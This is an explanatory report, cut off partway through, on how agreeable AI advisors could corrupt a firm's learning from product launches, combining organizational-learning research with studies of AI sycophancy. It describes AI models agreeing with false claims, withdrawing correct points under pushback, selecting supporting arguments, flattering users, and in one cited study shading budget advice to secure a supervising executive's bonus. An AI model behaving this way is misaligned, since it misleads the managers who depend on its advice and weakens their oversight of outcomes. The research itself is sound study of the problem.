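# How agreeable AI advisors could corrupt an organization's ability to learn from outcomes

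## How organizations learn from results, and what an agreeable AI advisor is

Organizational learning is the process of turning an organization's experience into routines that guide later action. A company tries something, compares the result with what it expected, settles on an explanation, and then may change how it works. Managers now use AI models in several of these steps. TechTarget's *AI sycophancy*, a trade-press guide for executives, cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of more than 9,000 business and human-resources leaders, in which 60 percent of executives regularly used AI to support their decisions. AI models tend to agree with what the person asking already believes.

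A hypothetical firm makes 60 product-launch decisions a year, and half of the launches miss their sales targets. The responsible manager discusses each plan with an AI model before the launch, then returns to the model months later, when the sales figures arrive, to work out what happened. If the model tends to favor the manager's view in both conversations, the firm might lose very little, because managers may discount the agreement or pick up useful facts along with it. But the firm might also stop learning from its 30 misses a year while its managers feel better informed.

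### The learning cycle

*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) offers the account of learning that best fits this firm. It starts from three observations about how organizations behave. People in them mostly match procedures to situations and seldom work out each choice from scratch. Those procedures are based more on interpretations of the past than on forecasts. People also judge outcomes against targets, and they distinguish success from failure more sharply than they distinguish degrees of either.

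After the launch firm releases a product, it compares sales with its target. Its managers then decide why the launch hit or missed the target, and their explanation becomes a routine, such as "never launch in the fourth quarter without a committed retailer". A routine here is a rule, procedure, strategy or shared belief that an organization follows and that outlasts the people who made it. A target is the level of performance the organization uses to separate success from failure, and it changes with experience. Managers use a routine more after it has met the target and less after it has failed. How hard they search for alternatives also depends on recent results.

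The explanation an organization settles on matters because, as Levitt and March point out, routines preserve the lessons of experience for newcomers but not the experience itself. A manager who joins in the third year inherits the fourth-quarter rule without having seen the two launches that led to it. If the original explanation was wrong, the manager cannot tell from the rule.

### Why the cycle is fragile even without AI

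Sixty launches a year are too few for the firm to tell reliably whether a pilot helps. Suppose it tries 30 of them in a pilot market first and sends the other 30 straight out, and suppose the pilot raises the chance of hitting the target from 45 to 55 percent. In about one year in four, the launches without a pilot would do at least as well by luck alone. To meet the usual statistical standard of an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 percent significance level, the firm would need roughly 390 launches of each kind. That would take thirteen years, and the market would change in the meantime. Constantly adjusting routines makes learning even harder because it changes the situation before anyone has understood it, and Levitt and March expect it to produce random drift more than improvement.

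Targets are a second weak point because they move with past results. Theorists commonly assume that an organization sets its target as some moving average of its past performance. If the launch firm sets each year's target near last year's typical result, about half its launches will miss in good years and bad years alike, so the miss rate carries almost no information about whether the firm is improving. When the target moves quickly, landing above or below it is nearly a matter of chance. A firm with a slow-moving target can keep beating it for years, which makes almost any routine the firm follows look good.

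The causes of results are also hard to identify. Competitors are learning too, so the same routine can produce different results at different times. People choose explanations that suit them. Leaders tend to credit successes to their own actions and blame failures on other people or outside forces. A policy's advocates tend to read its failure as a sign that nobody pursued it hard enough, while its opponents draw the opposite lesson. This disagreement helps somewhat, because people who opposed a plan temper euphoria about it afterwards.

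Researchers have described several kinds of false lesson in organizations that had no AI advisors. Superstitious learning is learning that feels convincing but rests on a wrong link between action and result. It often begins with misattributed success, a good result credited to a decision that did not cause it. In a competency trap, an organization gets good results with an inferior routine, so it keeps practicing that routine and never gets enough practice with a better one for the better one to be worth using. Levitt and March give the standard typewriter keyboard as an example. In a confidence trap, confidence grows faster than competence as experience accumulates.

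### Correcting the action, or revising what counts as success

In *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?*, Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguish two levels of learning. In single-loop learning, people notice an error and change their strategy, but keep the values and norms by which they judge performance. For example, marketing managers who see monthly sales fall short look for a new campaign to bring sales back to target. In double-loop learning, people change the values and norms as well. Argyris and Schön illustrate the difference with a thermostat, an analogy they take from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. Opening or closing a valve to hold the set temperature is single-loop learning, and changing the setting is double-loop learning.

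Double-loop learning, as originally defined, involves questioning the goal that a strategy serves. People often summarize it as "questioning assumptions", which is a bit too loose because single-loop learning can also revise the assumptions underneath a strategy. If the launch firm stops believing that customers buy on price and changes its advertising to suit, it is still in the single loop. It enters the double loop when its managers ask whether they should be aiming for early sales, given that meeting the target requires discounts that cut into the margin.

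Argyris and Schön describe a chemical firm that sets up a research division to produce growth. The division invents things, but exploiting them would take the company into consumer products, with short product lives and unfamiliar marketing, and the company also values predictable management. Making the division more efficient worsens this conflict between growth and predictability, which becomes a fight between two groups of managers. The managers learn little if one group wins by rank or the fight ends in a draw, but they do learn if they ask why each side holds its position and what it is meant to achieve. A private advisor that assured each side it was right would probably make that conversation less likely, though this is only a guess.

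### What makes an advisor agreeable

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to move its answers toward what the user believes or wants, further than the evidence warrants. An agreeable advisor is an AI system that is sycophantic toward the people who consult it on decisions.

If a manager mentions that a large retailer has just signed up, the model should rate the launch plan more highly, because it has new evidence. *BASIL* (Atwell and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to tests that only count how often a model changes its answer, since a change may be a rational update. Counting only changes from right to wrong avoids the problem but requires a known right answer, which a launch plan doesn't have. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) instead measures "inappropriate agreement", meaning validation where the context called for correction,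 qualification or resistance.

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. About 94 percent of the experts called sycophancy a significant problem, but the experts differed widely over which behaviors count as sycophancy. Four forms are worth distinguishing for the launch firm.

The plainest form of sycophancy is agreeing with a false claim. For example, a manager writes that the last two launches in a category hit their targets. One of them missed, and the model has the sales file, but it builds on the claim anyway. If the model lacks the correct information, its agreement is ignorance rather than sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer et al., 2025) therefore tests only questions that the model answers correctly when it isn't under pressure. A closely related form is giving way under pushback. The model calls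 a forecast too high, the manager objects without offering anything new, and the model withdraws the point. Of the 24 behaviors that Ye and colleagues asked experts to rate, switching from a correct to an incorrect position in this way got the highest sycophancy rating.

Selecting supporting arguments is harder to catch because every sentence in the answer can be true. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 participants which way they were leaning on economic and social decisions, then let some of them chat with an AI model. Averaged over 30 tasks, the model offered 63 percent more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. The effect on the eventual choice has to be measured separately.

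Flattery in tone is the fourth form, and the easiest to notice. Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), asked AI assistants for feedback on passages of writing and mathematics, with and without a remark about the user's own opinion of the passage. The feedback on the same passage shifted with the remark. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that models represent agreement and praise separately, and that they could turn either one up or down without the other. So an advisor that a firm has stopped from gushing may still leave out the arguments against a plan.

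An auditor has to know which form of sycophancy a test measures. Of the 70 papers in the review by Ye and colleagues, 44 covered open agreement with checkable errors, and only 16 covered slanted framing or selective evidence on matters of judgment, which make up most of a launch discussion. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested in one published benchmark and the least in another, because one tests factual rebuttals and the other tests social validation. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested four models with flawed managerial directives; some challenged the faulty assumptions and others went along with them.

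### How training on approval produces agreement

Developers commonly train a model partly on human judgments, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then adjust the first model so that it is more likely to produce answers the reward model scores highly.

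Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human feedback makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In the simplest case, the model has two possible answers, one agreeing and one correcting. Training multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by e^(βΔ), where Δ is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting, and β is how strongly training favors higher-reward answers. If the untrained model agrees 30 percent of the time and both Δ and β equal 1, the trained model agrees about 54 percent of the time. If Δ is negative, training makes the model agree less. To see how often Δ is positive, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts containing a user's error, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40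 percent of the prompts, and the correcting answers scored higher on most prompts.

Of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, 89 percent regard this kind of training as the main cause of sycophancy, but the newest data suggest its effect is weaker. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, examined three large sets of human preferences. The preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival only slightly more often than it was less agreeable, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this difference came from cases where agreement was appropriate. They also found two other sources of sycophancy. Training with an AI grader whose instructions stress values like supportiveness raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points in one small model. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised it by about 7 points across 14 models. The firm partly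 controls this last source, since it may well have chosen to tell its advisor who each manager is and what the manager thinks.

A developer can benefit from a model that agrees with users even where nobody rewards agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) presents a mathematical argument about a company that wants its model to look as reliable on the user's topic as advertised. If users check every answer at the same rate, the company's best policy is to exaggerate, because bold answers look well informed. The best policy shades some answers toward what the user already thought if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than welcome ones. Whether any developer behaves this way is an open question, but it is easy to imagine a launch manager with a deadline checking mainly the surprising answers.

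Much of this happens because users can approve of an answer immediately but can judge the advice only after the launch succeeds or fails. OpenAI's account of an update it had withdrawn, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), acknowledges that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found the same preference in two experiments on personal conflicts. Participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9 percent higher in quality and trusted the model more. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated a model less useful, and enjoyed it less, once its sycophancy went well beyond the usual level.

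Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured the harm from rating advice too early. They trained one shopping advisor on immediate approval and another on approval after the rater saw a simulated outcome, with an AI model standing in for the human rater in both cases. Then 200 people used the advisors to choose products whose features they could not see. On a five-point scale, users rated the first advisor 3.74 straight after the conversation and 2.65 once they learned whether the product met their needs, with a regret rate of 64 percent. They rated the second advisor 3.69 and then 3.71, with a regret rate of 23 percent. These shoppers learned the outcome within the same session, whereas the launch firm waits months, and by then the manager has closed the chat and may have told colleagues how helpful it was.

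### The two questions

Does persistent agreement damage the learning cycle, and what would reveal the damage? Nobody seems to have studied firms with agreeable AI advisors over several years, so any answer to the first question has to be inferred from experiments that mostly last minutes and research on organizations that had no AI.

The firm can't settle the second question by watching its hit rate, for the reasons above, but it can start by looking at endorsements. An endorsement is an advisor's statement that a plan is sound, and it is informative only if bad plans receive it less often than good ones. If the model endorses 27 of the 30 launches that go on to hit their targets and also 27 of the 30 that miss, a manager learns nothing from an endorsement about whether a launch will hit its target. The firm can also test the advisor directly with mirrored prompts. A user asks the same question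 twice, leaning in opposite directions, and checks how far the answer shifts to match.

Testing the firm takes longer and requires a decision record. Each dated entry lists a decision's forecast, the reasons for it and the advice received, and is written before anyone knows the result. With enough entries, the firm can check its managers' calibration, which is how closely their stated confidence matches how often their forecasts come true. For example, about 70 percent of the launches they gave a 70 percent chance of success should have met their targets. The record also gives managers evidence to use in an after-action review, a structured discussion of what they expected, what happened, why, and what to change. Without it, they will rely on memory, and perhaps on the advisor's account of why the launch missed its target.

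## Learning the wrong lesson before AI: competency traps, misattributed success and flattered executives

Firms drew false lessons from their results long before they had AI advisors. An auditor who doesn't know the errors firms ordinarily make will probably blame the advisor for some of them. Older research on chief executives and the people who flatter them also provides the closest human precedent for an agreeable AI advisor.

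### A competency trap in numbers

Suppose the launch firm has an established routine that earns $100,000 per launch. A new routine earns $60,000 on its first use and $5,000 more with each further use, until it levels off at $140,000. The table leaves out luck and gives all amounts in thousands of dollars.

| Use of the new routine | Profit on that launch | Average profit so far | Running total against the old routine |
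|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 60 | 60 | −40 |
| 5th | 80 | 70 | −150 |
| 9th | 100 | 80 | −180 |
| 13th | 120 | 90 | −130 |
| 17th | 140 | 100 | 0 |
| 25th | 140 | 113 | +320 |

A manager who tries the new routine three times sees an average profit of $65,000 and goes back to the old one. A manager who compares averages after 16 tries would also go back, because the new routine has averaged only $97,500. Over a full year of 60 launches, the new routine would have earned the firm $1.72 million more than the old one.

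The longer the firm stays in the trap, the better its reasons for not switching, because practice usually improves the old routine too. As Levitt and March note, organizations choose among routines while also getting better at the ones they use. If the old routine gains $1,000 with each use, it earns $120,000 after 20 more launches. The new routine now takes 13 uses to match it instead of nine, and the firm gives up $390,000 before then instead of $180,000. The new routine's eventual advantage has also halved, to $20,000 a launch.

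The trap is less likely when a new routine improves quickly with practice. If the new routine improved by $20,000 with each use, it would match the old one on the third try, and most managers would notice. The trap is also less likely when the new routine has much more potential than the old one. Firms that switch quickly among routines run a higher risk because they drop each one before they have practiced it enough to benefit. The trap is therefore most likely when the better routine is only moderately better and slow to master, and those same conditions make the trap hard for an outsider to spot.

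Denrell and Le Mens (2020), in *Revisiting the competency trap*, show that the bias can arise without impatience or a failure to explore. Even a rational learner with foresight, who follows the best possible strategy for dividing effort between trying new options and using known ones, comes to prefer options that start high and get worse with practice over options that start low and get better, when both have the same expected value. For example, the learner would come to prefer a routine whose profit falls from $130,000 to $70,000 over one whose profit rises from $70,000 to $130,000.

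They trace the bias to a difference in which errors get corrected. A firm that overrates a routine discovers its mistake by continuing to use it, but a firm that underrates one stops using it and gets no new results that could change its mind. The bias is strongest against routines that improve with practice, because their earliest results are their worst.

Even well-run firms normally neglect some better routines, so finding one in an audit isn't evidence that managers were careless or that an advisor flattered them. To blame the advisor, an auditor would have to show that managers now give up sooner than they used to on routines that are slow to show results, or return to them less often.

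### What successful organizations overlook

*The Myopia of Learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) describes a wider set of blind spots. Organizations simplify confusing experience, for example by splitting into departments that each judge their own results, and they specialize in what they already do well. Both habits improve performance on average, but they lead organizations to overlook failures and anything distant in time or place.

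When a firm overlooks distant times, short-run improvement crowds out the abilities it will need later. Ford became extremely efficient at making the Model T, then had to shut its factory for a long time to change over to the Model A. Market power can have a similar effect. A firm that can make customers adapt to its products gets little practice at adapting to customers, and it may not have time to learn when its power fades.

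Distant places are other parts of the organization, or the larger system around it. Marketing and production departments each test their own strategies and ignore the effect on the other. In the launch firm, marketing might conclude that deep opening discounts work because sales hit the target, while the factory pays overtime to fill the orders. The same thing happens between firms. The firm that experiments bears the cost, but its competitors can copy what works, so each would rather wait for someone else to try, and if they all wait, there is nothing to copy.

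Learning hides failures partly by making them rarer. People who have become competent in one field may then expect to succeed as often in fields they don't know. Confident people also draw lessons from the outcome they expect before the actual one arrives, and later reinterpret the actual outcome in their favor.

Promotion makes this worse, because organizations give power to people with good records, and some of those records are due to luck. Suppose ten managers at the launch firm are equally able and handle six launches each, and every launch has a 50 percent chance of hitting its target. The chance that at least one manager will hit five or six targets is more than two in three. The firm promotes that manager, who then hits about half, like everyone else. But by then the manager may be teaching others the method, and colleagues who used the same method and missed have less influence over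 what the firm believes.

Rare events distort confidence in either direction. Levinthal and March expect nuclear safety engineers to become overconfident, because almost every year passes without a disaster whatever they do. They expect scientists to underrate their chance of a major discovery, because almost every year passes without one.

An auditor shouldn't take frequent change as a sign of health either. Most new ideas are bad, and even good ones tend to do poorly at first, so a firm whose expectations stay high can abandon one idea after another without practicing any long enough to judge it. Levinthal and March call this the failure trap.

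### When almost any routine seems to work

Superstitious learning takes its name from a 1948 experiment in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner dropped food into pigeons' cages at regular intervals, regardless of what the birds did. The pigeons began to repeat whatever they had been doing when the food first appeared, such as walking in circles.

Managers are in a similar position when their evaluation of a result barely depends on what they did. According to Levitt and March, only an exceptionally bad routine will be recognized as a failure when times are very good, when targets are low, or when euphoria leads people to reinterpret results favorably afterwards.

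Suppose that in a boom a good routine hits its target 95 percent of the time and a poor one hits it 90 percent of the time. If a firm uses each for 20 launches, the poor routine will do at least as well as the good one nearly four times in ten. Most firms wouldn't run this comparison. They would use one routine, see it succeed, and become committed to it. Which one they keep depends mostly on what they happened to try early on.

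A low target has the same effect even without a boom, and a target that adjusts slowly can stay low for years. Even when the target was demanding, managers can reinterpret a failure as a success. If a launch sells 6,000 units against a target of 10,000, for example, they can agree that its real purpose was to establish the brand.

The reverse happens in very bad times. If every routine fails, the firm keeps changing routines in search of one that works, and its people may feel they are learning a great deal. An auditor therefore needs to know how good or bad a year was before giving much weight to the lessons a firm drew from it.

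### Confidence traps in bank mergers

Managers may never find out whether an acquisition worked, because the acquired company's accounts are merged into the buyer's. Zollo (2005), in *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, calls this outcome ambiguity. Levitt and March's account of superstitious learning rests instead on causal ambiguity, in which managers know the result but can't tell what produced it. In Zollo's confidence trap, managers who can't tell how well their earlier deals went treat the number of deals as evidence of skill.

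Competence in this theory means understanding which actions lead to which results, which is different from the ability to carry out a task well. Intel's managers built highly productive chip factories, but their confidence stayed below their ability. They copied existing factories down to the color of the walls because they weren't sure what made the originals productive. Banc One was overconfident. It had converted the computer systems of many acquired banks, then ran into a long period of instability at a Colorado bank that was already partway through its own conversion.

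Zollo proposes two tests for a confidence trap. The weaker test is whether the current deal tends to perform worse when managers think more highly of their past deals. That pattern could have other causes, such as managers working harder after deals they were unhappy with. The stronger test is therefore whether the negative relation gets steeper as the firm does more deals. It should get flatter if experience is correcting managers' view of their own ability.

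In 1996 Zollo surveyed the 250 largest US bank holding companies. Of these, 164 had made acquisitions since 1985 and had not been bought themselves, and 51 replied. After removing incomplete replies and banks with too few deals, Zollo had 29 banks and 167 acquisitions, made between 1986 and 1995. One senior manager at each bank rated the bank's deals on a five-point scale from "many problems" to "great". Zollo measured a bank's past success as the share of its earlier deals rated in the top two grades.

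Zollo measured actual performance by abnormal stock returns over the 36 months after each deal. An abnormal return is the bank's return minus the return on a portfolio of companies of similar size and market-to-book ratio. The managers' ratings barely correlated with these returns (0.06). The managers may have misjudged their deals, but the share price is also a rough measure of any single deal, especially a small one.

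The results support both tests. The coefficients below relate a bank's past success to the return on its next deal, with past success and the other factors measured in standard deviations.

| Relation with the return on the current deal | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Past success, before adding interactions | −0.21 | 0.05 |
| Past success, full model | −0.14 | 0.05 |
| Change in that relation with more earlier deals | −0.18 | 0.04 |
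| Change with more written tools | +0.19 | 0.07 |
| Change with more varied deals | +0.14 | 0.06 |

The average return in the data is −0.13, which suggests that Zollo recorded returns as fractions. If so, among banks with average experience, those whose opinion of their past deals was one standard deviation higher had returns 14 percentage points lower over three years. For banks one standard deviation above average in experience, with roughly 21 earlier deals, the difference was 32 points. The number of earlier deals by itself had no clear relation to returns.

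Variety among the acquired banks and what Zollo calls codification both weakened the trap. Zollo measured variety by how much the acquired banks had differed in profitability, and codification by counting written and software tools such as due-diligence checklists, integration manuals and staffing models. Zollo argues that written post-mortems should also help, because they force managers to spell out what led to what. But the count doesn't include post-mortems, so the study doesn't test whether they protect a firm. Banks that write manuals may also be better managed in other ways.

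Zollo concludes that banks one standard deviation above average in these tools avoid the problem. By the paper's coefficients, this is true only for banks with average experience, where −0.14 and +0.19 roughly cancel out. For a bank that is also one standard deviation above average in experience, the relation is still −0.13. Such a bank would need to be about 1.7 standard deviations above average in tools to bring it to zero.

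Zollo raises regression to the mean as another possible cause of the weaker result. In its simple form, it doesn't explain a negative correlation, because the lucky manager at the launch firm falls back to the same 50 percent as everyone else, not below it. But a stock return measures a change in price, so if investors had already bid up banks with a reputation for good deals, those banks could have poor returns afterwards even if their managers had learned nothing false. A longer run of admired deals might push the price up further, so the stronger test doesn't clearly rule out this explanation.

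The sample raises further doubts. Only 31 percent of eligible banks replied, and the 29 banks analyzed are 18 percent of those eligible. The banks that replied were larger than the rest but similarly profitable. Deals that one bank made within a few years of each other also share much of the same 36-month stock history, so the 167 deals contain less independent information than 167 unrelated deals would, though Zollo reports that adjusting for the most active banks made little difference. The managers gave all their ratings in 1996, after the deals, so the ratings reflect how they remembered earlier deals, not how confident they were when they made the next one.

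*Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* (Zollo, 2009) reports the same pattern in US bank mergers, including both protective factors. It is a later version of the same research, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The tests are probably more useful to an auditor than the estimates, because a firm that keeps dated forecasts can run the tests without relying on anyone's memory.

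### What flattery did to chief executives

Managers in the bank study became overconfident through their own experience, but praise from other people can have the same effect. Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, studied 451 chief executives of US companies with more than $100 million in sales. One manager they interviewed had congratulated a chief executive on leading a company through a difficult period. The manager said that industry conditions had been improving and might have been the main reason for the recovery, "but I didn't mention that".

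In January 2001, the researchers surveyed 1,350 chief executives, and 42 percent replied. They also surveyed 7,683 directors and senior managers who dealt with the chief executives who had replied, and 41 percent of these colleagues responded. Those colleagues said that in the past year they had, on average, slightly exaggerated the chief executive's insight on a strategic issue 3.64 times and voiced agreement they didn't fully share 3.31 times. If the colleagues who didn't respond behaved like those who did, a chief executive received roughly one such exaggerated compliment a week.

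The study measured overconfidence by taking each chief executive's rating of their own strategic judgment and leadership and subtracting their colleagues' rating. It measured strategic change over the next two years by shifts in the company's advertising, research, equipment, overheads, debt and range of businesses.

Chief executives who received more flattery were more overconfident, and overconfident chief executives changed strategy less when their companies were doing poorly. Both results are very unlikely to be due to chance, with t-statistics of 9.5 and −9.0 against a usual threshold of about 2 in either direction. The simple correlations are modest, at 0.24 between flattery and overconfidence and −0.26 between overconfidence and strategic change. Companies that changed less also performed worse later. At companies with poor results, boards were eventually 64 percent more likely to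 dismiss chief executives who had received one standard deviation more flattery. This increase is relative, so the rise in percentage points depends on the baseline dismissal rate.

Flattery had no significant correlation with how often colleagues gave chief executives negative information about performance, competitors, the industry or the execution of the strategy. Flattered executives had the information and still changed course less, perhaps because they blamed temporary conditions or poor execution by others. An auditor therefore can't conclude that an AI advisor's praise is harmless just because the advisor always lists the risks of a plan.

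Colleagues' low private opinions of a chief executive probably explain little of the link between flattery and overconfidence, because flattery had almost no correlation with those opinions (−0.03). A low opinion could have raised both measures, since it gives a colleague more room to exaggerate and would widen the gap between the executive's rating and the colleagues' rating. The link also held when Park and colleagues adjusted for earlier overconfidence in the 313 cases where they could.

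The study is observational, since no one assigned executives to receive flattery, and it excludes chief executives who left within three years of the survey. It still gives fairly good evidence that agreement leads to overconfidence and that overconfidence slows the response to failure. An audit of an AI advisor would have to check each step separately.

### Turning to friends after bad results

Chief executives also choose whom to ask for advice. *Getting by with the Advice of Their Friends* (McDonald and Westphal, 2003) combined a large survey on executives' advice contacts with company records. When their companies performed poorly, chief executives sought more advice from executives at other companies who were friends or similar to them, and less from acquaintances and people unlike them, so they got less challenge when they needed it. Their companies were then less likely to change strategy.

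Causation may run the other way, since a chief executive who has already decided to keep the current strategy may call friends for support, in which case their advice changes nothing. Still, later work fits the view that the source of advice matters. In Park and colleagues' data, chief executives who sought more advice from people who weren't friends, or whose professional background differed from theirs, changed strategy more. McDonald, Khanna and Westphal (2008), in *Getting Them To Think Outside The Circle*, linked patterns of advice-seeking to better company performance. Cambridge Judge Business School, summarizing a review of research on executives' advice-seeking, adds that it may be too late to look for advisers with different perspectives once a company is in desperate trouble.

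An AI model can supply facts and perspectives that a manager's friends lack, as an acquaintance might, but it can also adopt the manager's own view of the problem, as a friend might. If managers turn to it mostly after bad results and it mostly agrees with them, it could play the role that friends played in this study, though none of these studies shows that this happens.

### Why employees become yes-men

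An employer can accidentally give employees a reason to flatter. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows how this happens when a firm has to judge employees' work subjectively. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* outlines the setup. A boss wants to estimate some quantity, and an employee can estimate it more accurately by working harder. The boss also has a rough private estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss can reward effort only by comparing the employee's answer with that private estimate.

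In a simplified example, an analyst's study predicts sales of 10,000 units, with a typical error of 1,000. The manager's private guess has a typical error of 2,000, and the analyst's bonus depends on how close the report comes to that guess. The analyst then hears from a source with a typical error of 1,000 that the guess is about 14,000. These errors are independent, and the analyst knows nothing else about demand.

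The manager's opinion is evidence about sales, so an honest analyst should move toward it a little. The rumor of that opinion includes both the manager's error and the source's, so its variance as an estimate of actual sales is 5 (in millions), against 1 for the study. The honest analyst therefore gives the rumor one-sixth of the weight and reports about 10,700. The rumor is a much better guide than the study to the manager's guess, with a variance of 1 against 5, so an analyst who wants the bonus gives it five-sixths of the weight and reports about 13,300. The evidence doesn't justify the difference of roughly 2,700 units, which corresponds to sycophancy in an AI model.

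In this example, the analyst's character makes no difference. If the analyst didn't know what the manager thought, an honest report would earn the most. The bonus still encourages careful work, which tends to bring the report closer to the manager's guess. According to Prendergast, a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its employees honest. The pressure to conform also tends to centralize decisions.

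Most of this applies to a machine with no career to protect. An AI model can learn to agree without a bonus if its developers trained it on the approval of people who couldn't check its answers. Users also tend to tell it what they think, often in the same message as the question, so it rarely has to rely on rumors about their views. The firm in Prendergast's model pays workers for reports close to the manager's own view because it has to motivate effort, and that need doesn't carry over to an AI model. The launch firm also can't change the incentives, since the developer has already trained the AI model. We can't tell from the theory how large the effect is in an AI model, and the mixed evidence on training from human approval suggests that it varies.

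### Flattery without ambition

Flattery harms a chief executive through what the executive comes to believe, so the flatterer may not need an ulterior motive. Motives matter mainly because people discount praise they suspect is self-serving. Park and colleagues cite research showing that people readily recognize flattery of others but are less suspicious when they are flattered themselves. An AI advisor with nothing to gain from a manager might seem even more sincere than a human flatterer. But managers may instead learn that it praises everyone and stop listening. The studies of executives can't settle which happens.

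It's also unclear whether managers see an AI model's credibility as closer to a peer's or a newspaper's. Favorable press coverage had no separate relation with strategic change once the researchers accounted for colleagues' flattery. They suggest that chief executives respect their peers' judgment more than journalists'.

The effect of status probably doesn't carry over to AI advisors. Directors and managers flattered chief executives most when those executives stood well above them in the corporate elite, since people of higher status can help with board seats and promotions. An AI model gains nothing from a person's rank and could agree as readily with a junior analyst. This would spread the problem to people whom nobody flattered before. A manager who uses the model every day could also hear more exaggerated agreement in two months than a chief executive in the survey heard in a year.

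Human flatterers can also turn against the person they flatter. INSEAD Knowledge reports research by Gareth Keeves, James Westphal and Michael McDonald, who found that managers who flatter their chief executive quickly come to resent them. The article suggests this resentment might help explain why managers around Al Dunlap, a chief executive whom investors successfully sued for fraud, were so quick to help investigators. An AI model won't report a manager's mistakes out of resentment, so the launch firm may have no way to find out what the advisor told the manager unless the firm keeps the conversations.

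## How an agreeable advisor distorts each step of learning

A manager at the launch firm might consult the advisor at six points in the life of one product: forming the plan, setting the target, watching early sales, judging the result, explaining it, and writing down the lesson. Agreement can do different damage at each point, and it leaves different traces in the firm's files. Most of the research on these steps tested AI models without managers, so it shows how an advisor is likely to answer but not how a firm will act on the answer.

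### Forming the plan

Suppose half of the firm's plans are good, meaning that they would hit their targets, and the advisor endorses 90 percent of good plans and 85 percent of bad ones. Out of 200 plans, it endorses 90 good ones and 85 bad ones. A manager who gets an endorsement should raise their estimate of the plan's chance of success from 50 percent to about 51 percent (90 in 175).

If the manager thinks the advisor endorses only 40 percent of bad plans, the same endorsement raises the manager's confidence to about 69 percent. The extra 18 points come entirely from the manager's mistaken view of the advisor. Asking again makes the error larger. A manager who gets three endorsements in separate conversations and treats them as independent will become 92 percent confident. Even if the answers were independent, the correct figure would be only 54 percent. They aren't independent, because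 the same model is responding to the same manager's description.

The advisor's rare objections are more informative than its endorsements. It objects to 10 good plans and 15 bad ones, so an objection should lower the manager's estimate of a plan's chance of success from 50 to 40 percent. A manager who learns to dismiss objections loses the more useful part of the advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann make a similar point with a mathematical model of two users who lean toward opposite views. Users who underestimate the advisor's sycophancy mistake the excess agreement for evidence in favor of their own views, so they end up further apart than users who judge it correctly. A manager who knows exactly how agreeable the advisor is won't be misled on average, but won't learn much from its endorsements either.

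Some plans contain a premise that no advisor should accept. Ozturk Birim and colleagues gave four models an order to convert half of a company's bottle customers to tubes while keeping bottle sales at their current level. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected the premise. GPT-5.1 noticed the problem but tried to work around it, and DeepSeek 3.2 accepted the premise.

The visible signs at this step are that plans come out of the conversation unchanged and that the advisor endorses launches that later miss about as often as launches that later hit. One year of records can't distinguish an endorsement rate of 85 percent from one of 90, but it can easily show that the manager's figure of 40 percent is wrong, because the advisor will have endorsed about 25 of the 30 launches that missed, not the 12 that figure implies.

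### Setting the target

The same four models did worse with a target that was merely too low. Ozturk Birim and colleagues described a product meant to relieve a global loneliness epidemic and defined "broad market adoption" as 100 users in the first month, which almost any launch would reach. Only Claude challenged the figure, and the other three recommended a course of action based on it.

The researchers used one scenario for each kind of flaw and didn't test whether the models would have questioned the number if someone other than the user had proposed it. The three models may have overlooked the problem without deferring to anyone, which would affect the firm in the same way but might require a different remedy.

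An advisor can also recommend decisions that hit a target while harming what the target was meant to protect. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) told eight AI models that a chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the company's operating income reached $9.8 million. The models advised on whether to fund a $75,000 research program or an $80,000 marketing campaign. In some trials the company was on course to beat the target by $40,000. In others it was on course to miss by $30,000, so cutting the spending would secure the bonus. Two sentences in the instructions stated whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

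When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1 percent of the budget, compared with 4.3 percent for models that reported to the auditor. Every model had instructions to be objective, and nobody asked for help with the bonus. The gap is suggestive but falls short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.065), and three of the eight models showed no effect. Stronger evidence comes from a follow-up in which four models recommended cutting an extra 12.2 percent when the bonus belonged to their supervisor and an extra 4.2 percent when it belonged to another executive.

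The recommended funding amounts show this behavior. Funding the research program at $45,000 instead of $75,000 closes the gap exactly. Among models reporting to the chief executive, 9.7 percent of recommendations fell between $40,000 and $50,000 when the target was at risk, compared with 2.2 percent when it was safe. At the launch firm, an auditor could look for discounts and shipping dates that push sales just past the target, and for targets that managers lowered after talking to the advisor.

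### Watching progress

In the weeks after a launch, the advisor can mislead a manager by choosing which true facts to mention. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

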